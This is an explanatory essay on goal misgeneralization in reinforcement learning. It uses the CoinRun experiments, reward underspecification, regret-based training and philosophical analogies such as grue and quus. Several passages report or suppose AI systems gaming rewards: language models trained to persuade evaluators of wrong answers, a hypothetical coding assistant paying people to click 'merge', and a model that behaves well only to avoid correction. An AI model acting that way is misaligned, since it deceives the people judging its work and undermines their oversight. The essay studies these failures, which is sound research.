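# What counts as the intended goal when training reward is consistent with several goals

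## The problem: a reward that fits more than one goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, often a game or a simulation, and receives a number, the *training reward*, for what it does. Over many attempts, the training method adjusts the agent to increase this reward. In the simplest case, the agent learns from nothing else. Training produces a *policy*, the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. Designers choose a reward hoping that a policy that earns it will also do what they want in situations that never came up in training. This can fail even if every reward was correct, because the same rewards can fit several goals, and those goals may call for different actions in new situations.

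### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. Software generates each level from a random seed, so the supply of new levels is practically endless. Cobbe and colleagues drew their training and test levels from the same distribution, so the coin lay at the end in both.

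In June 2021 a group that had formed at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, changed that one detail. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) was the first account, and the conference paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), followed a year later. In the group's version, reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode (one attempt at one level), and nothing else earned a reward. Throughout training the coin lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and learned to reach the coin reliably. The group then tested it on levels where the coin was placed at random somewhere the character could reach.

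The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and clearing obstacles. Because it sometimes ran into the coin by accident, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it. The real agent hit the coin somewhat more often than that, so it did not ignore the coin completely, but the general pattern held across training runs with different random seeds.

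A team at DeepMind got the same result with its own modified CoinRun. In the hand-picked videos that accompany *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent reaches the end of the level without the coin, and the episode times out with a reward of zero.

### Naming the parts

The change from coins at the end to coins anywhere is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those in testing or use. Before the shift, "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward on every level, because a character that reached the end also reached the coin. Langosco and colleagues treat "get the coin" as the *intended goal*, the goal that the designers or experimenters say the agent should pursue. "Get to the end" is a *proxy goal*, one that earns the same or nearly the same reward in training but calls for different behavior elsewhere.

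A coin on a ledge halfway through the level is a *distinguishing situation*, because the two goals require different actions there. The original training levels contained no such situation, so the two goals were in an *exact tie*. A few such situations would have made it a *near tie*. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of training levels, the agent missed it far less often in testing. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) similarly divide levels into distinguishing and non-distinguishing ones, and treat the case where distinguishing levels are very rare in training and very common in deployment as the dangerous one.

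A reward is *underspecified* when it is correct everywhere the agent received it but fits more than one goal. Which goal the agent learns then depends on the *inductive bias* of the model and its training method, meaning their tendency to settle on one solution among those that fit the data equally well. For CoinRun, jbkjr and Langosco suspect that the agent learned to run to the end because it only has to keep moving right, which is a very simple behavior.

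An underspecified reward can produce an agent with quite orderly preferences that nobody chose. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained each of 108 agents to walk through mazes to an object of a particular colour and shape. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a second object. After training, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects, a choice it had never faced, and recorded which object it reached first. A single score per object, fitted on three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, though nothing in the training reward required such consistency.

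### What "goal" means here

Saying that the CoinRun agent "wants" to reach the end is a claim about its behavior. An agent's *behavioral objective* is the goal that best describes what it does, whether or not it represents a goal internally. jbkjr and Langosco tie this idea to the intentional stance from philosophy, in which an observer explains and predicts a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. If "it is heading for the end" predicts the agent's moves on new levels better than "it is heading for the coin" does, then reaching the end is the better description of its goal, even if no one has found a representation of the end inside the network.

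There is a good reason to define the term by behavior, and CoinRun itself supplies it. The agent's network has two outputs. One, the actor, picks the next action; the other, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for images from different parts of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just short of the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stayed there or come back. The actor carried on through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. A researcher who had opened up the network to look for "the goal" might have come away with the wall, which would have predicted the wrong behavior. (Strictly, then, "get to the end"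 is a convenient label for conduct that "keep moving right" fits better.)

Some researchers discuss goals inside the network, which is a legitimate but separate topic. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) introduces the further concept of "internally-represented goals", which covers explicitly learned reward models and learned representations that play a similar role.

Describing a policy's goal by its behavior also has limits. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that looks for cheese in mazes. The policy went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner where the cheese used to be in others. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three features of the maze, including the cheese's distance from the point where the two routes split, was right 82.4%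 of the time. Neither "its goal is the cheese" nor "its goal is the corner" summarizes this network well, because where it goes depends on the maze. Experimenters should check that a single behavioral objective is enough before reporting one.

### Lost skill and wrong rewards

After a distribution shift, a CoinRun agent may also fall to an obstacle or get stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues classify this separately, as a capability failure. An observer has no grounds for ascribing some other goal to a stuck agent. *Goal misgeneralization* requires that the agent keep its skills after the shift and use them to pursue a goal other than the intended one.

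Distinguishing the two failures matters because more skill fixes the first but can worsen the second. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of reward. A better model of the world should make the agent more competent in new situations. But if its model of reward is systematically wrong, the same improvement lets it pursue the wrong goal more competently. Langosco and colleagues add that an incompetent agent risks only accidents, whereas one that keeps its skills can steer into arbitrarily bad states.

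A *misspecified reward* is a different fault, in which the reward favors behavior that the designers do not want. Agents often exploit such a reward, which Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) call specification gaming in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example in which feedback from human evaluators in effect rewarded language models for persuasiveness. The feedback made the models better at convincing the evaluators that the models' answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. The reward in CoinRun was not misspecified, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), because the agent receives it if and only if it collects the coin.

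Langosco and colleagues use the score to distinguish a misspecified reward from the CoinRun agent's failure. Both lead to unwanted behavior, but an agent with a misspecified reward scores well, while the CoinRun agent scores badly because it leaves behind the coin, which is worth a reward of 10. The test is useful, but it assumes that the reward still measures the right thing on the new levels.

These terms are less settled than the definitions suggest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that misspecification often comes from under-specification, which groups together two problems that are better kept separate. A misspecified reward reinforces the wrong behavior, while an underspecified one reinforces the right behavior on every training level but provides no training signal on the levels that would separate the goals. A system can have both problems.

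### Two designers, one agent

Suppose a second designer had used the same game to train an agent to reach the end of the level, perhaps because she is building a character that finds exits. A coin already lies at every exit, so she gives a reward of 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. She uses the coin only to mark the end of the level. She trains on the same 100,000 levels with the same network and random seed, and gets the same agent, with identical network weights.

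Then someone scatters the coins. The agent runs past them to the exit, as before, and the designer is delighted because it has learned the goal she intended and ignores coins that no longer mark the exit. If it had turned aside for a coin halfway through the level, she would have called that goal misgeneralization, with "get the coin" as the proxy goal. The labels "intended" and "proxy" are now swapped and the verdict is reversed, although the training run and the agent's behavior are the same.

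The example is invented, but published work comes close to it. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to walk to a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralization "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". Color and shape had been tied in training, so whether the agent erred depends on which one its designers meant it to pursue. The original description of CoinRun has the same ambiguity. Cobbe and colleagues say the goal of each level is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level", which mentions both the coin and the end. They had no need to separate the two, and an agent that ran right and dodged well would have passed their tests.

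One could object that the two designers also share the code that computes the reward. On the scattered levels, that code would still reward the agent for collecting coins and give it nothing for reaching the exit. On this view, the second designer wrote a misspecified reward and got lucky. She can reply that her code was right on every level she wrote it for, and that the agent never received reward on any other. Both positions are defensible, and which one is correct depends on how far the code determines the intended goal on levels that nobody had in mind when writing it. The experiment alone cannot settle that.

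So the designers can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether anything went wrong. To settle this, they have to say what makes one of the goals that fit the reward the intended one. It could be the reward's code or the designer's purpose, but a purpose can be vague, or can form only after the surprising result has come in.

Even if everyone agrees that the coin was the intended goal, it is still unclear whether the failure lies with the agent, the training method or the designer. The agent did nothing that its training had discouraged, and the training method found a policy with full reward, as it was supposed to. The designer put the coin in the same place 100,000 times. The usual description, "the agent learned the wrong goal", puts the fault on the agent, which had no way of knowing that the coin was the goal.

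Researchers and governments' advisers already draw on the example of a cartoon character running past a coin to reason about AI systems that people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin result to explain how general-purpose AI could come to act against its developers' intentions. Brown and Young point out that the most advanced systems go through several stages of training, some explicitly meant to shape the values the system acts on, and that researchers cannot yet predict well how the results carry over to new situations. If the verdict on a small game depends on an intention that the reward did not specify, the same verdict on a language model needs at least as much care, because its designers' intentions are harder to state and many more than two goals fit its training.

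## Listing the goals that the training reward leaves open

Designers need to know which goals are consistent with the training reward before they can argue about which one was intended. To find out, an experimenter can write down candidate goals, work out how much reward a skilled agent pursuing each one would earn in training, and search the training levels for situations that distinguish between them. She needs only the game and the code that computes the reward, so she can do this before training an agent.

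### Writing down the candidates

The best way to find candidate goals is to look at what never changed during training. In CoinRun the coin never moved, so any goal that refers to its position is a candidate. In experiments by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned to move right, to reach the top right corner of a maze, or to collect the keys that open rewarded chests. *Goal Misgeneralization* adds a hypothetical assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's social life. Alice always met her friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" worked as well as "book what Alice prefers". Few designers would have thought to list the absence of a pandemic as a fixed feature of the training data.

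The table applies the first two steps to CoinRun, for an agent skilled enough never to die. The last column shows what the agent does when the coin lies on a ledge halfway through the level.

| Candidate goal | Reward per training level | Coin on a ledge halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 10 | Takes the coin |
| Get to the end | 10 | Runs past it |
| Keep moving right | 10 | Runs past it |
| Take the coin and go to the end | 10 | Takes the coin |
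| Obtain reward | 10 | Takes the coin |
| Avoid the coin | 0 | Runs past it |

The goal "take the coin and go to the end" comes from *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a blog post about which of the available goals an agent is likely to adopt. An agent that avoids the coin gets no reward in training, so the reward rules out that goal, along with standing still, running left and most other behaviors.

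"Obtain reward" belongs on the list for every experiment, because an agent that pursues reward skillfully earns full reward by definition, whatever the reward is for. To separate this goal from "get the coin", an experimenter would need a level where the game gives reward without a coin, or gives none for collecting one, perhaps because of a bug. Scattering the coins doesn't separate the two goals, because the code still gives a reward of 10 for a coin wherever it is.

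A goal can fit the reward perfectly without being the one the agent learns. In one experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know, with a partner that knew the order. The agent could observe its own past reward, and besides learning from reward, it was trained to predict where the partner was. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it despite being penalized repeatedly, which shows that it had not learned to pursue reward.

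The candidate becomes more worrying when people give the reward. The same paper imagines a programming assistant that learns from human judgments of its code and whose goal is to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts the code. In training, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. Later, the assistant finds that it can pay people to click. The list for such a system would also include a model that behaves well only to avoid correction.

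No experimenter can be sure that her list of goals is complete. An incomplete list is enough to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, since Langosco and colleagues needed to show only that a plausible proxy existed. But claiming that a reward leaves just one goal open requires a complete list.

### Exact ties

An exact tie can be defined with notation from Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average on level $\theta$ when goal $R$ determines the reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. Goals $R$ and $\tilde R$ are exactly tied if the same policies are best for both on every level that training can produce:

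$$\arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a weaker, one-way condition. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, though the reverse need not hold. Suppose a piece of cheese lies on the only route to the corner of a maze. A mouse that heads straight for the corner picks up the cheese as fast as possible, but a mouse that wants only the cheese can stop there. The best policies for the two goals therefore differ, yet training on this level never penalizes a mouse for preferring the corner. An experimenter who worries about a particular proxy should therefore check the one-way condition.

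More training of the same kind does not break an exact tie, and in CoinRun Bayes' rule shows why. Imagine a learner who is trying to work out what the reward is for. She considers two hypotheses, "the end" and "the coin", and updates on the data $D$ from each episode:

$$\frac{P(\text{end}\mid D)}{P(\text{coin}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{end})}{P(D\mid\text{coin})}\times\frac{P(\text{end})}{P(\text{coin})}$$

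The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than the other. On the training levels, both hypotheses predict a reward of 10 at the same moment and nothing before it, so the ratio is 1 for each episode and $1^n = 1$ after $n$ episodes. If she started out thinking "the end" was three times as likely as "the coin", she will still think so after 100,000 levels.

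Now suppose the coin moves once, and she reaches the end without it and receives no reward. If she allows a 1% chance that the game records any given reward wrongly, the likelihood ratio for this episode is 0.01/0.99. Her odds, which the 100,000 other levels could not change, go from 3 to 1 in favor of "the end" to 33 to 1 against it.

The same equation applies to an observer who tries to infer a trained agent's behavioral objective from its moves. Langosco and colleagues make the probability of each objective proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the agent's moves under that objective. If two objectives make the same moves equally likely on every training level, recordings from those levels don't change how probable the observer should consider one objective relative to the other.

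### Why training is only loosely Bayesian

Training a network resembles this kind of reasoning only loosely. Inductive bias acts as the prior, since it settles what the data leave open. But training produces a single policy rather than a probability for each goal. According to *Goal Misgeneralization*, which policy it produces can depend on the network's random starting values as well as its inductive bias.

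More importantly, training adjusts the policy to earn reward, whereas the Bayesian learner tries to infer what the reward is for. A single CoinRun episode refutes the hypothesis that the reward is for moving right, because the agent moves right for many steps and gets nothing until it touches the coin. But a policy of moving right (and dodging well) earns full reward on every training level, so training doesn't correct it. A goal can therefore survive training even though the Bayesian learner would have rejected it on the same evidence.

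The guess in *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* is that a network tends to learn the simpler of the surviving goals. The argument is that a simple goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters, so many more parameter settings implement it and training is more likely to reach one of them. The post proposes experiments but reports none. A commenter on the post suspects that the order in which the network learns things matters more.

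### The same problem in reverse

Researchers had already met this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward an agent is pursuing by observing its optimal behavior. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two ways the behavior can fail to identify the reward.

*Representational unidentifiability* is harmless. An agent that values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 makes the same choices in every environment as one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh compare this to counting money in dollars or in cents. "Get the coin, worth 10" and "get the coin, worth 1" therefore count as one candidate goal. Adding a constant is harmless only if the agent keeps receiving it after the episode would have ended. Otherwise, a bonus for every step before the coin could teach a CoinRun agent to delay reaching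 it. A reward that is the same in every state also fits any behavior, and no experiment can rule it out.

*Experimental unidentifiability* is the serious kind, in which the observed behavior is optimal under two rewards that would lead to different behavior in another environment. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to this case because an agent may not encounter the situations that separate its goal from the intended one until testing.

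A toy example in *Goal Misgeneralization* shows how different the surviving rewards can be. An assistant infers Alice's taste in flights from two of her past choices. It looks for weights on cost ($c$), stops ($s$) and night travel ($n$) under which she chose the best flight both times. Her choices impose four inequalities, which reduce to three:

$$3c\ge s,\qquad n\ge c+s,\qquad c+n\ge s$$

Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes expensive flights, stops and night flights, and she dislikes stops most. Those weights satisfy the inequalities, but so do 1, −5 and 2, which would mean she likes expensive flights at night. Both sets fit because Alice picked the only nonstop flight each time, and a strong dislike of stops is enough to explain that. The assistant settles on the second set and books the worst flight available.

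Amin and Singh describe the general case in the same terms. Each observation of optimal behavior adds linear inequalities, and the rewards that satisfy all of them form a region with flat sides. Repeating the experiment adds no new inequalities, but changing the environment does, and these can shrink the region. An experimenter who can design the environments freely needs only a few to remove all the experimental unidentifiability.

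*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a simple procedure. Every state has an unknown value to a person, between −1 and 1, except for a reference state whose value is 0. From each state the person can either stay or move to the reference state. The experimenter adds a known reward to each state and watches what the person does. Staying shows that the unknown value plus the known reward is at least 0, and leaving shows that it is at most 0. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values for all states at once, so seven demonstrations determine every value to within 0.01. If the task never changes, the values stay unidentified, although an agent could perform that task perfectly by copying the first demonstration.

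*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a related result for agents whose reward includes a bonus for varying their actions. An observer who sees such agents act in sufficiently different environments can recover the reward up to a constant.

These results assume an agent that already has a reward and acts on it optimally (or, in the last case, with a known kind of randomness). No one can assume that much about a trained network. Still, the results suggest a practical lesson for experiments like CoinRun, which is that 100,000 levels with the coin at the end are no better than one for telling whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level.

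### Near ties

If a few distinguishing levels do get into training, pursuing the proxy costs some reward. The cost may be very small. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the coin lies somewhere else in 2% of training levels, and that an agent heading for the end hits it by accident on 40% of those. The agent then misses the coin on the other 60%, and each miss costs 10, so the average cost per level is

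$$0.02\times0.6\times10=0.12$$

A perfect coin-seeker would average 10 and this agent averages 9.88, so an experimenter who watched only the average would probably be satisfied. But on the worst level, where the agent is certain to miss the coin, it loses the full 10. Fixing other failures may also raise the average more than teaching the agent to seek coins. An agent that still dies on 3% of levels loses an average of 0.3 from those deaths, more than twice the 0.12 it loses by ignoring coins.

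So for any reported case of goal misgeneralization, it is worth asking whether training provided no evidence against the proxy or only weak evidence. In the original CoinRun experiment, it provided none. In other runs, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of levels, about 2,000 in 100,000. This made a large difference, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a DeepMind paper, reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level found it anywhere in the level during testing.

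The 2% figure is not a general threshold. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and made the region larger from one run to the next. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese's location until the region was quite large, even though the proxy had become imperfect.

*Monster Gridworld*, another game from *Goal Misgeneralization*, is a case of weak evidence. The agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when one of five monsters catches it, unless the agent is carrying a shield, in which case the shield and the monster both disappear. Picking up a shield earns nothing. The researchers trained agents on 25-step episodes and tested them on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields is usually sensible. In the longer episodes, the agents often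 destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a board without monsters, and they behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists five candidates for this game. "Collect apples" and "collect shields" both fail in training. Three others might do about equally well:

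- collect shields and apples
- collect shields while there are monsters, and then apples
- collect exactly five shields, and then apples

*Goal Misgeneralization* points out that the rewards were enough to tell apples from shields, because the agent got reward for apples and never for shields. A learner trying to explain the reward would have noticed this, but a policy that picked up too many shields lost little reward in such short episodes. The agents collected too many shields while still collecting apples, so "collects both" describes them only roughly.

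*Keys and Chests* is harder to classify. In this maze game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

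An agent that collected keys but never opened a chest would earn nothing in training, so the reward rules out collecting keys as the whole goal. It leaves open a goal closer to "collect every key, and open chests along the way". Training contained weak evidence against that goal, because an agent that puts off opening a chest gets its reward later, and later reward counts slightly less. But training contained no evidence about what to do with more keys than chests, since keys were always scarce. The strength of the evidence can therefore differ between parts of the same behavior.

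The list of goals that the reward leaves open can also change as the agent improves. *Goal Misgeneralization* also introduces *Tree Gridworld*, where an agent earns 1 for each tree it chops and trees grow back faster when more are standing. The agent learns in one continuous run. At first it chops so badly that chopping faster is always better, so its experience gives it no evidence against the goal "chop as fast as possible". It gets that evidence only after it becomes good enough to clear the forest and does so. Its reward then stays near zero for a long time before it learns to leave trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never recovered.

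### Training on the worst levels

The difference between 0.12 and 10 in the worked example is a reason to judge a policy by its worst levels instead of its average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues examined whether doing so prevents goal misgeneralization, using training methods that other researchers had developed. They define a proxy goal by whether it calls for behavior similar to the intended goal's in most training situations, not by the reward it earns there.

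They begin by proving that ordinary training can fail. With rewards scaled so that each level gives a reward between 0 and 1, they assume that training finds some policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels in training, $\alpha$, is at most $\varepsilon$, then one of the policies that meet this standard pursues the proxy perfectly and does badly by the intended goal wherever the two conflict. This policy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, and therefore at most $\alpha$ on average. The theorem shows that training could produce this policy, not that it probably will, because it ignores inductive bias.

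The alternative they studied relies on *regret*, which is the most reward any policy could earn on a level minus the reward the given policy earns. An end-seeker in CoinRun has a regret of 0 when the coin is at the end and 10 when it misses the coin. *Minimax expected regret* training looks for the policy with the lowest average regret when an adversary can choose any mix of levels to make that regret as large as possible. The adversary would give an end-seeker only levels where the end-seeker misses the coin. Choosing levels for low reward would work less well, because the adversary could then pick levels that no policy can solve.

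A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is guaranteed to earn an average reward, measured by the intended goal, within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of levels it meets in use. This is because a policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix of levels, including the one in use. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to know what the proxy goal is. However, the levels in use must belong to the set from which the adversary chooses, and the bound is looser if the agent cannot see the whole level.

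Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the approach in three maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner. In another, it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. Levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy made up between 0.001% and 10% of training, with 0% and 100% for comparison. With ordinary training on random levels, agents pursued the proxy until the share of these levels reached about 10% in the corner and key games, and 1% in the dish game.

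The regret-based methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. One trains on a store of levels with high estimated regret, and another also makes small edits to the stored levels. In the corner game, every version succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When given the exact best score for each level, the editing method was robust in all three games at every share above zero. At zero, the adversary has no distinguishing levels to choose, but edits that could create them still prevented the failure.

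The exact best scores came from an algorithm that solved each maze, which can't be used in most environments. Without it, the methods estimate the best possible score on a level using the highest score the agent has achieved there. This estimate misled the adversary in Keys and Chests, because agents rarely achieve a high score by chance when chests are scarce. The editing method did worse than ordinary training in that environment.

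The approach also assumes that the reward is reliable on the distinguishing levels. The adversary cannot calculate the regret of running past a coin on a ledge unless the coin has a defined value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, note that reward functions may be wrong in such cases, and suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as underspecified there. In CoinRun, the code sets the coin's value at 10. But the designer who wanted an agent that finds exits used the coin only to mark them. The adversary would scatter her coins, assign her agent a regret of 10 for each one it passed, and train it out of the behavior she wanted.

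## Why the training data alone cannot name the correct goal

The adversary could penalize missed coins only because the reward code gave every coin a value. The training data alone would not have been enough, because they fit both designers' goals. This suggests that, in general, when a proxy goal and the intended goal fit the training data equally well, the proxy goal is an equally valid reading of the data.

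Part of the claim is already established, since a likelihood ratio of 1 gives a learner no reason to change her mind. But the claim is also about what makes a goal correct. If it is true, the training data don't determine which goal is correct, so even a learner of unlimited intelligence could not work it out from the data alone.

Philosophers have argued about similar claims since the mid-twentieth century, using examples about emeralds, arithmetic, vending machines and frogs. The comparisons with CoinRun are analogies, because these arguments were not about reinforcement learning.

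### Grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman discussed an invented word, *grue*. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a future time $t$, or if it is blue and no one observes it before $t$. If $t$ is the start of 2036, every emerald that people have examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the first generalization predicts that a new emerald dug up in 2036 will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

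Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not set it apart from "green", because which word needs a date depends on the words a speaker starts with. He paired "grue" with *bleen*, a word for things that are blue and observed before $t$, or green and not observed before $t$. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before $t$, and bleen otherwise".

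Goodman accepted that people should expect green emeralds, but he wanted to know why "green" is a suitable word for predictions when "grue" fits the evidence equally well. He answered that "green" is entrenched, meaning people have used it successfully in many past predictions.

A similar goal is easy to invent for CoinRun: "take the coin on the 100,000 training levels, and avoid it on all others". An agent with this goal earns 10 on every training level, so the rewards fit it as well as they fit "get the coin". If fitting the data were enough to make a goal valid, this goal and endlessly many others would be valid. The claim that exactly tied goals are equally valid is therefore true if "equally valid" means "fit the data equally well". Goodman's example doesn't show that the goals are equally reasonable, and almost everyone would agree that expecting blue emeralds is unreasonable.

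However, "get to the end" is a much more natural goal than anything involving grue. People agree on the right prediction about emeralds and argue about why it is right, whereas the two CoinRun designers disagree about which goal is correct.

Goodman also distinguished generalizations that evidence can confirm from accidental ones. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but a man in a room who is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are third sons. The software put the coin at the end of every training level. A designer may consider this an accident of how she built the levels, but nothing in them made it look more accidental than the fact that obstacles kill.

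### Quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) is about meaning rather than prediction. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, *quus*:

$$x \oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

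All her past sums agree with both functions, so the skeptic argues that nothing about them makes 125 the right answer rather than 5. She could appeal to the method she learned for adding, but the skeptic can reinterpret the words of the method in the same way.

The skeptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, but asks what fact about the woman shows that she meant addition. We can eventually check whether new emeralds are green or blue, but doing new sums won't answer the skeptic's question, because the dispute is about which answer fits what she meant before.

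This makes quus a closer parallel to CoinRun than grue is. Watching the agent on new levels can reveal its behavioral objective, but not what it should have done there. A designer who has only ever pictured coins at the end of a level is like the woman who has only added small numbers. Everything the designer thought about the game before the test may fit both "get the coin" and "reach the end".

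Still, if the skeptic's argument succeeds, it applies to every word and rule, not just the designer's. It gives no more reason to doubt the meaning of "get the coin" than the meaning of "plus", so experimenters don't need to refute it. The ambiguity between the coin and the end is an ordinary one, and people can usually resolve it by asking the designer which she wants when the coin is not at the end. Anyone who still questioned what she meant by "coin" would also have to doubt that "plus" means plus.

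### A vending machine in Panama

Goodman's and Kripke's examples depend on artificial definitions. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) uses a real kind of machine, an American soft-drink machine with a device that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the device into a physical state that Dennett calls Q. Sometimes a worthless metal slug also puts it into Q, and people say the device has made a mistake. According to Dennett, the device counts as a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector only because of what its designers, builders, owners and users intend.

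Now suppose someone ships the device to Panama. Standard vending machines cannot distinguish US quarters from the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984, because American mints struck both from the same stock. If the local soft-drink company chooses the device because it can detect quarter-balboas, then accepting a quarter-balboa is correct from the first day, and accepting a US quarter is a mistake. The reverse was true in the United States, although nothing inside the device has changed. Adding a counter of accepted coins wouldn't show which kind it is supposed to accept.

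The case of the two designers with identical agents is much like that of Dennett's vending machine. In both, the same behavior can be right or wrong depending on what people want from the device. Dennett expected his opponents to accept this account of the vending machine. They disagreed when he extended it to human minds, but an argument about CoinRun doesn't depend on that extension.

Dennett also considered a case in which the device arrives in Panama by mistake and no one has chosen a new purpose for it. Its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa then means nothing, and later ones count as correct only after someone has recognized that the device is useful there and begun using it. He held more generally that when several interpretations of a thing's function are well supported, there is no fact about which is right. If that is correct, a designer's purpose could also fail to settle which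 goal is correct. A designer who never cared whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level may not have intended either one over the other.

### The frog and the fly

Some philosophers have tried to explain function and error using only a history of selection, without appealing to anyone's intentions. Their standard example is a frog that feeds itself by snapping at anything small, dark and moving. Bergman lists three candidates for what the frog's internal state represents: a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving object. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake on the first two readings but not on the third.

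The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains Jerry Fodor's argument that natural selection cannot settle whether frogs aim at flies or at small, dark, moving things. If the two always went together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. Survival here corresponds to reward in training, where two goals can likewise earn exactly the same reward.

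The usual reply, that selection depends on causes, works for hearts but not for the frog. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but evolution selected hearts for pumping, because only pumping helped animals survive. The frog caught its food by responding to small, dark, moving things, so the response and the food both contributed to its survival.

Philosophers have therefore added further principles, which lead to different conclusions. Ruth Millikan looks at what had to be true for the frog's response to benefit it. Snapping fed the frog only when food was there, so she concludes that the state represents frog food. Karen Neander looks at what the frog's visual system could respond to. It could not detect nutritional value, so evolution cannot have selected it for doing so. She concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving.

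By analogy, Millikan's and Neander's approaches favor different goals in CoinRun. Moving right earned a reward only when the agent touched a coin, so Millikan's approach favors "get the coin". But the trained agent's behavior depended only slightly on where the coin was. On Neander's approach, training can't have selected the agent for a sensitivity it didn't have, which favors "get to the end" or "keep moving right". Both arguments also depend on what triggers the reward and what the agent responds to, which are facts beyond the training record.

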